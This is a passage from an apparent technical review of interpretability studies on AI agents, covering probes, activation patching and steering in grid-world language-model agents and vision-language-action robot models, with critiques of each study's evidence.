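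Causes could be localised for some behaviours and not for others, which is an empirical question. Failing to find a responsible component in one network doesn't show that none exists, especially when steering at one position worked so well. The strongest part of the argument is that a frozen step can't show how a plan developed, so researchers need some way to compare the steps of a run.

### Finding the step where a run goes wrong

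In *From Actions to Understanding*, listed at ICML 2026, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues try to locate the point where an agent leaves a successful path. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older open model, to act in two text-based simulators. ScienceWorld has school science tasks, such as testing whether an object conducts electricity, and AlfWorld has household chores.

To score a step, they restart the agent from that point several times and let it finish the task:

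step reward = average final reward over the continuations from that step

This method applies resampling to an agent's actions instead of the sentences in a chain of thought. Suppose an agent has to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. If it starts searching the shelves and eight of ten continuations from there succeed, that step scores 0.8. If it then tries to open a drawer that doesn't exist and only one of ten continuations succeeds, the score falls to 0.1, which shows that the run went wrong at that step. The method can therefore find an error several steps before its consequences appear. Researchers must be able to rewind the environment, which they can do in a simulator but usually not on a live website.

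A score of 0.4 is harder to classify. Kaur and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that judges a new case by how unusual it would be among known examples, called the calibration set:

p = (calibration examples at least as unusual + 1) / (calibration examples + 1)

If the calibration set has 99 successful steps and only three of them scored as low as the new step, then p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. This is below a threshold of 0.1, so the new step is too unusual to count as successful. The researchers make the same comparison with failing steps, and label a step only if it fits one group and not the other. If the new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the method mislabels at most 10% of successful steps as failing, and at most 10% of failing steps as successful.

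They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the residual stream at each step from 2 to 10. Across the four reported layers, accuracy was 83–100% on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, 50–100% on new kinds, and 60–95% in AlfWorld. They conclude that the fine-tuned model has separate internal directions for success and failure.

The guarantee covers only the labels. The probe results are much less certain than the percentages suggest. Every AlfWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with only 20 test examples at each step. In ScienceWorld, the accuracies for familiar tasks at step 7 are 83% and 92%, which fit 10 and 11 correct out of 12. The method also leaves out ambiguous steps, so the probes may have been tested only on the clearest cases.

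It is also unclear what the probes detect. Their accuracy was highest at step 2, the first step reported, reaching 100% in ScienceWorld and 95% in AlfWorld, although an agent has hardly had time to drift by then. A probe could achieve this by recognising which tasks are difficult, and the paper reports no control that would rule this out. Comparing two runs of the same task, one on course and one not, could test this.

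Steering provides only slight evidence that the model uses these directions. Adding the success direction once, at step 3, raised accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1%. Further training on preferred and rejected runs raised it by 6.8% but required far more resources. The researchers call the steering result preliminary.

### Decoding an agent's map and plan

Whether an agent succeeds or fails gives only a crude description of its plan. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for how the agent represented its own position, the goal's position, and its next moves. The agent, OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, received the full grid of walls and open squares as text and had to cross it by choosing one move at a time.

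The researchers took activations from the last few tokens before the model started to reason. They trained a probe to predict what each square of the grid contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. A small non-linear network was about 70% accurate, and a linear probe was 39.1% accurate. The decoded map placed the agent and the goal in several neighbouring squares at once, but the top prediction for each was on average less than two squares from the true position, even in 15 × 15 grids.

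If the agent acts on the decoded map, moves that are wrong on the real grid should often be right on that map. On average, 58% of these wrong moves were. Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the agent's failures to an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than to a lack of direction towards the goal.

A map unrelated to the agent's beliefs would also match many of the wrong moves, because two of the four possible moves are right when the goal lies diagonally across open squares. Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the 58% is coincidence. Overall, the real grid accounted for the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%).

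To find multi-step plans, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once. It wasn't given its earlier predictions, so it couldn't use them to work out later moves. They also varied the decoder's size, since a larger decoder should do better if it was solving the maze itself. The two-layer version did best overall and the four-layer version did not consistently beat it, which counts against the idea that the decoder was solving the maze.

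After the model had reasoned, the probes' accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the map but rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. The decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider layout and longer plans towards the next action.

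They compare the 7.3% with random guessing, which would succeed 0.25^5, or about 0.1%, of the time. But paths through a grid often continue in a straight line. If an agent repeated its previous move 70% of the time, a decoder that always predicted five identical moves in a random direction would be right 0.25 × 0.7^4, or about 6%, of the time. A decoder that relied only on this tendency could therefore come close to the reported result. Correct predictions on routes with turns would be better evidence of a plan.

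The fall in map accuracy also applies only to the few tokens the researchers probed. The map could still be available at the grid's tokens, where later passes could read it through attention. The next-move decoder is probably missing much of what the network represents, because its accuracy rises to only two-thirds by the end of the reasoning, when the model has usually settled on a move.

Activation patching didn't show that the agent uses the decoded map. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a 7 × 7 grid so that the correct move changed, then patched activations between the two versions. Patching any one of the three tested layers changed none of the 456 actions. Patching all layers at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the answer, always changed the action. In 144 control runs where the correct move was the same in both versions, patching never changed the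 action, so it wasn't simply disrupting the model.

The failure of single-layer patches suggests that the cause is spread over several layers. This gives Aghzal and colleagues some independent support, because the model and task are different from theirs. The success of all-layer patches is weaker evidence, because replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as editing the grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer nearly copies the answer. Neither result shows that a map in the middle of the network produced the move.

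### When an observation contradicts the plan

An agent adapts when it changes its plan in response to a conflicting observation. To explain this, researchers have to find out whether the observation changed the agent's internal representation of the situation, and whether that change affected the next action.

Adaptation can fail in several ways. Over-persistence means continuing with a plan despite evidence against it. A booking agent might keep trying to pay after the page has changed the date to Saturday, either because it missed the new date or because it registered the change and went ahead anyway. Goal drift means gradually moving away from the original goal over a long run. Such an agent might correct the date, then buy the cheapest ticket and ignore the noon deadline. These failures need different fixes, but an observer who sees only the wrong ticket can't tell them apart.

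Kaur and colleagues report that their agents often kept going in the wrong direction after leaving a successful path. Arghal and colleagues saw something similar when they hid parts of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. Neither more reasoning effort nor a record of its past moves and reasoning helped. GPT-5.1, a stronger commercial model, had the same problems, except that it didn't run into walls.

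An agent that walks towards a known dead end may be choosing again at every step without using what it has learned, even though it appears to be following an old plan too persistently. In their reasoning text, the models usually discussed only the current position and the next move, and rarely mentioned what they had already tried. The researchers call this "tunnel vision". This explanation rests on informal inspection of the reasoning text, which may omit part of what influenced the move.

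Behaviour can also suggest a goal that nobody gave the agent. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that training text, in which keys usually mean progress in a game, competes with the instruction to take the shortest path.

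That explanation is plausible, but the agent might also have misjudged whether the key was useful, which would be a false belief rather than a rival goal. The agent's attraction to the key also isn't evidence of goal drift, because the researchers didn't test whether it grew during a run. They could test this by placing identical keys early and late on long routes.

The grid world would also suit a direct test of adaptation. Arghal and colleagues had planned to test whether the agent recovers from setbacks and whether its decoded beliefs change accordingly, but they gave up the partly hidden grids because the models navigated them so badly. They could instead block a corridor halfway through a run on a fully visible grid. If the decoded map still showed the corridor as open, the agent would probably have failed to register the change. If the map showed the corridor as blocked but the decoded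 plan still went through it, the agent would have failed to use its updated belief in its plan. To confirm either diagnosis, they would have to change the map or the plan inside the network and show that the next move changed to match. Their single-layer patches couldn't do this.

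## What can be read inside agents that see and move?

The agent in the grid world received its map as text and chose one of four moves. A robot arm has to work from camera images and produce precise movements many times a second, while the objects around it may move. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images, a written instruction and the state of the robot's body, such as the position of its hand, and outputs motor commands. Developers usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images and text, and training it to imitate recorded demonstrations.

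### From images to motor commands

Some VLAs output movements as tokens, much as agents that use graphical interfaces output clicks. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, divides the range of each kind of movement into 256 bins and outputs seven tokens per action. Three shift the hand, three rotate it and one sets the gripper.

Other VLAs use flow matching, which starts from random noise and turns it into a movement in several steps. In training, the network sees a mixture of noise and a demonstrated movement, and learns which way to go:

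x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1

target velocity = x_1 − x_0

Here x_0 is the noise, x_1 is the demonstrated movement and t runs from 0 to 1. If the noise is 0.8 and the demonstrated movement is 0.2, the velocity is −0.6, so ten steps of −0.06 turn the noise into the movement. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, takes ten such steps to produce 50 future actions at once. A separate 18-layer network, called the action expert, generates these actions while attending to the VLM. Other VLAs use diffusion heads, which also refine noise into a movement.

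Taken literally, this report's definition of deliberate processing would cover every action made this way, because a half-finished movement is an intermediate result that the network revises. It is more informative to look for intermediate results such as a subgoal or a choice of object, which could change what the robot does next.

### Two speeds in one robot

Large models are slow at controlling robots. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) notes that RT-2, an early VLA with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three actions a second, compared with about 50 for a small traditional controller. Many designs therefore run a VLM only occasionally and have it pass a signal to a smaller network that moves the robot. *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its model for humanoid robots, calls the VLM System 2 and the action module System 1. *Latent Bridge* (2026) measured a later version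 of that model and found that the VLM took 63 milliseconds and the action module 27. Running both each time allows about 11 updates a second, while running the action module alone would allow 37.

Cui and colleagues don't count GR00T N1 as a two-speed system, because its action module has no live camera input of its own. In their own system, the VLM, LLaVA-7B, reads a camera image and the instruction, followed by one extra learned token. The system compresses the final activation at that token from 4,096 numbers to 512 and passes it to the controller, which also receives current camera images and the arm's position. The controller acts at every step, while in the final tests the VLM updated either every 10 steps or once in 60, the longest the controller runs on one task.

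A long gap between updates leaves the controller with old information, as happened with the Talker in the sleep coach, while a short gap saves little computation. *UniFS* (2026) calls this a frequency dilemma.

### Steering speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for familiar concepts in the MLPs of VLAs. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is:

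MLP output = Σ activation_i × value vector_i

The researchers decoded each value vector into the tokens it makes most likely. Many of the vectors still had recognisable themes after robot training, even though the model then output only actions. To steer the robot, the researchers chose 10 or 20 neurons with a theme such as "fast" and set their activations to a fixed value.

In simulation, activating "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's hand move 28% further on average than activating "slow" ones. On a real arm running a different vision-language-action model, π0-FAST, activating "low" and "slow" neurons had the intended effect, but the results for "high" and "fast" neurons looked similar to those without intervention, with only ten trials per condition. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unsteered action, so the researchers measured the actions the steered model output, not how the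 arm would have behaved under its control.

### Observers and a controller

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted linear probes, which they call observers, to OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. The observers accounted for 81–100% of the variation in the robot hand's position. They predicted its next movement less accurately, especially with data from real robots.

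The controller uses an observer to make the smallest change that brings a prediction within a chosen limit. For an average activation x, with weights W and constant b:

prediction = W · x + b

shift = (limit − prediction) × W / ‖W‖²

Suppose the observer predicts that the robot will lift an object 0.15 metres, the limit is 0.10, and W is (3, 4). The shift is −0.05 × (3, 4)/25, or (−0.006, −0.008), which lowers the prediction to 0.10. The formula guarantees a change only in the observer's prediction, so the researchers also had to test what the robot did.

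They ran these tests with π0.5, using 100 trials per method in simulation and 50 on a real arm. The table gives the share of trials with the preferred outcome:

| Preferred outcome | Unmodified | Reworded prompt | Value vectors | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
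| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller added about 1% to the computing time. Limits on lifting height also worked, but so did clipping the motor commands, which requires no knowledge of the network.

The behaviour changed in the predicted direction, which is evidence on the third rung of the ladder. What the observers detect is less clear. The researchers fitted them to trials of the unmodified robot on the same task, so if the banana usually lay on one side, an observer could have learned to detect that side rather than the fruit. Swapping the two objects would show which it had learned.

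The mug example is the closest of these cases to a plan, because the robot's approach has to prepare for how it will later hold the mug. But the controller can intervene at every forward pass, so its success doesn't show that the network chose a grasp early and kept to it. Researchers could test this by steering only the first part of the approach and checking whether the grasp still changed.

### What averaging removes

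Buurmeijer and colleagues average activations over token positions before reading them. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, show when this can destroy information that the robot needs. They trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five VLAs and found features for 79 concepts to do with motion, objects and space. Some autoencoders processed each position separately, while others processed the average over positions. The researchers then replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot act:

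| Model | Success, each position separately | Success, average over positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

π0.5 has one position for each of its 50 upcoming actions. If an invented activation is +2 while the arm reaches out and −2 while it withdraws, the average is zero and the network can no longer tell the two apart. The averaged autoencoders for π0.5 reconstructed their own input with over 95% accuracy, so a good reconstruction score gave no warning.

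The damage also depends on how researchers put the result back. In OpenVLA-OFT, the damage disappeared when they added a correction to the original activations instead of replacing them. This explains why Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller can use an average. The controller adds the same shift at every position, which preserves the differences between positions, and it acts in the VLM, not the action expert.

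Depending on the model, deleting a single feature had no effect on success in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task, which suggests that several features carry the same concept.

### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues also tested whether a vision-language-action model (VLA) heads for an object or follows a path to where the object used to be. They recorded activations while the robot did one task, then inserted them while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In π0.5, the robot's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the requested one 99.6% of the time, and it completed the requested task in only 2.6% of trials. When they inserted random vectors of the same size, the movements were closer to the recorded task about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

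The researchers conclude that the network holds "coordinate-bound" motor programs, which move towards fixed positions in the workspace whatever the scene contains. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the 99.6% figure makes it seem. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action positions, and layer 17 is the last of its 18 layers, which are numbered from zero. Replacing the last layer's output is close to replaying the recorded motor commands, so almost any network would repeat the old path.

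In their trials on a real arm, they moved an object 10–15 centimetres. When they inserted the recorded activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without the insertion, it went to the object's new position, so the unmodified robot was using the scene, at least for a displacement of that size. However, in a benchmark the paper cites, moving objects slightly reduced π0.5's success to 38% at most, which suggests that the model depends on familiar positions.

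The results for other models are also weaker than they look, since the match was not far above chance in SmolVLA (52%) or GR00T N1.5 (57%). In SmolVLA, inserting activations into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while inserting them into the VLM mostly made the arm stall.

A better test of where the goal is stored intervened earlier in the network. The models received no instruction, and the test edited the VLM's activations at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of the five models this restored the choice of goal, while edits taken from the wrong task did not. The edits can't have simply replayed a recorded movement, because the rest of the network still had to work out the movement from the current scene.

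### Does the robot follow the instruction or the scene?

A robot can do what it was told without using the instruction, if the scene leaves only one likely task. Grant and colleagues removed the instruction in simulated tasks of two kinds. In the "object" tasks, the scene usually makes the target clear. The "goal" tasks share one scene, so only the instruction says which to do. These are the success rates:

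| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, none | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

All four models therefore use the instruction when they need it to choose between goals, but they may not use all of it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Probes could identify the type of instruction from late layers with over 99% accuracy, so those layers contained this information even when it had little effect on behaviour.

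Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested which words in an instruction matter. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instruction by substituting a synonym or a more general word, reversing a direction, naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the text. They then patched activations in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured the change in prediction error.

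Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing text, but weakly to the names of absent objects. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right one. A model that used the noun to find its target should have reacted much more to the absent object's name.

The reaction to directions shows that the words influence the movement, but not that the model interprets them correctly. The researchers always measured error against the original demonstration, so if "left" becomes "right", the error rises whether the arm correctly goes right or just moves erratically. Their findings about individual layers are more reliable for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. They relied mainly on attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching, and its results correlated with those of activation patching at 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09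 in π0.5.

This matters for any claim that a robot is carrying out a stated plan. Suppose a robot displays "I will put the soup in the basket" and then does so. If it would have done the same without the sentence, the sentence didn't cause the action, and reading it wouldn't help an operator predict what the robot will do in a new kitchen. The operator would have even less reason to trust a prohibition such as "I will not touch the knife." To test the claim, researchers should use a scene that allows several tasks, change only the stated plan, and check whether the robot carries out the new one.

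### What these studies leave out

The interventions have mostly changed immediate properties, such as speed, height, grasp or the object the arm reaches for. Grant and colleagues cite one that produced a sequence. Li blended the internal representations of two instructions, and π0 chained the two behaviours into a new task. Because Li supplied the combination, this shows that the model can carry out a sequence but not that it planned one. None of the studies described here found and changed a representation of a later step, such as fetching the milk after the soup. They therefore can't yet explain a trajectory-level failure in which the robot grasps every object cleanly but does things in the wrong order.

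### Does the slow module deliberate?

In a two-speed robot, the VLM would be the natural place for such a plan. But "slow" describes how often a module updates. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that the official materials on Helix, a prominent commercial system, don't describe in detail how its slow module reasons.

Cui and colleagues tested what their own VLM contributes. They counted how many tasks the robot completed out of five in a row, averaged over 1,000 simulated sequences:

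| System | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the VLM | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With extra training for the VLM, updated every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| The same, updated once in 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The VLM made almost no difference with standard instructions but helped more with reworded ones. Updating it more often hardly mattered, and in an earlier test this was true even when the objects were moving.

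To find out why, the researchers compared the VLM's signal with the vectors for ordinary words. The closest words were mostly the object, action and spatial terms from the instruction. When the researchers moved a block to the left, the signal's similarity to "left" and "right" barely changed. The extra training in the table made the VLM predict the arm's movements from its signal, so it had to use more of the image.

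This VLM seems mainly to translate an instruction into a form the controller can use. It may do some silent reasoning in that one pass, for instance to interpret unusual wording. But its signal can stay frozen for the whole task without loss, so the VLM isn't using it to revise a plan as the task unfolds.

*Hume* (2025) describes a slow module that more plausibly deliberates, because it keeps and compares intermediate results. It generates several candidate movements, estimates the value of each and uses the estimates to guide its choice. It remains to be shown whether the estimates reflect what each movement would lead to, or only how closely the movement resembles successful demonstrations.

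For systems that pass a vector between modules, researchers could test for a subgoal by changing that vector while keeping the instruction fixed. Suppose a robot is told to put a red block in a drawer. In one run the drawer is closed, so the robot should open it first. In another the drawer is already open, so the robot should start by picking up the block. If the vector from the VLM encodes a subgoal, using the open-drawer run's vector in the closed-drawer run should make the arm reach for the block before opening the drawer. If the vector encodes only the instruction, the swap should change nothing. Moving the block before the swap would show whether the arm heads for the block itself or repeats a recorded path.

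A further test could show whether the VLM revises the subgoal. Researchers push the drawer shut after the robot has opened it. If the VLM makes the correction, its signal should change back and the arm should reopen the drawer. When researchers freeze the signal, the arm should leave the drawer shut. If the arm reopens the drawer even with the signal frozen, the fast controller made the correction by itself.
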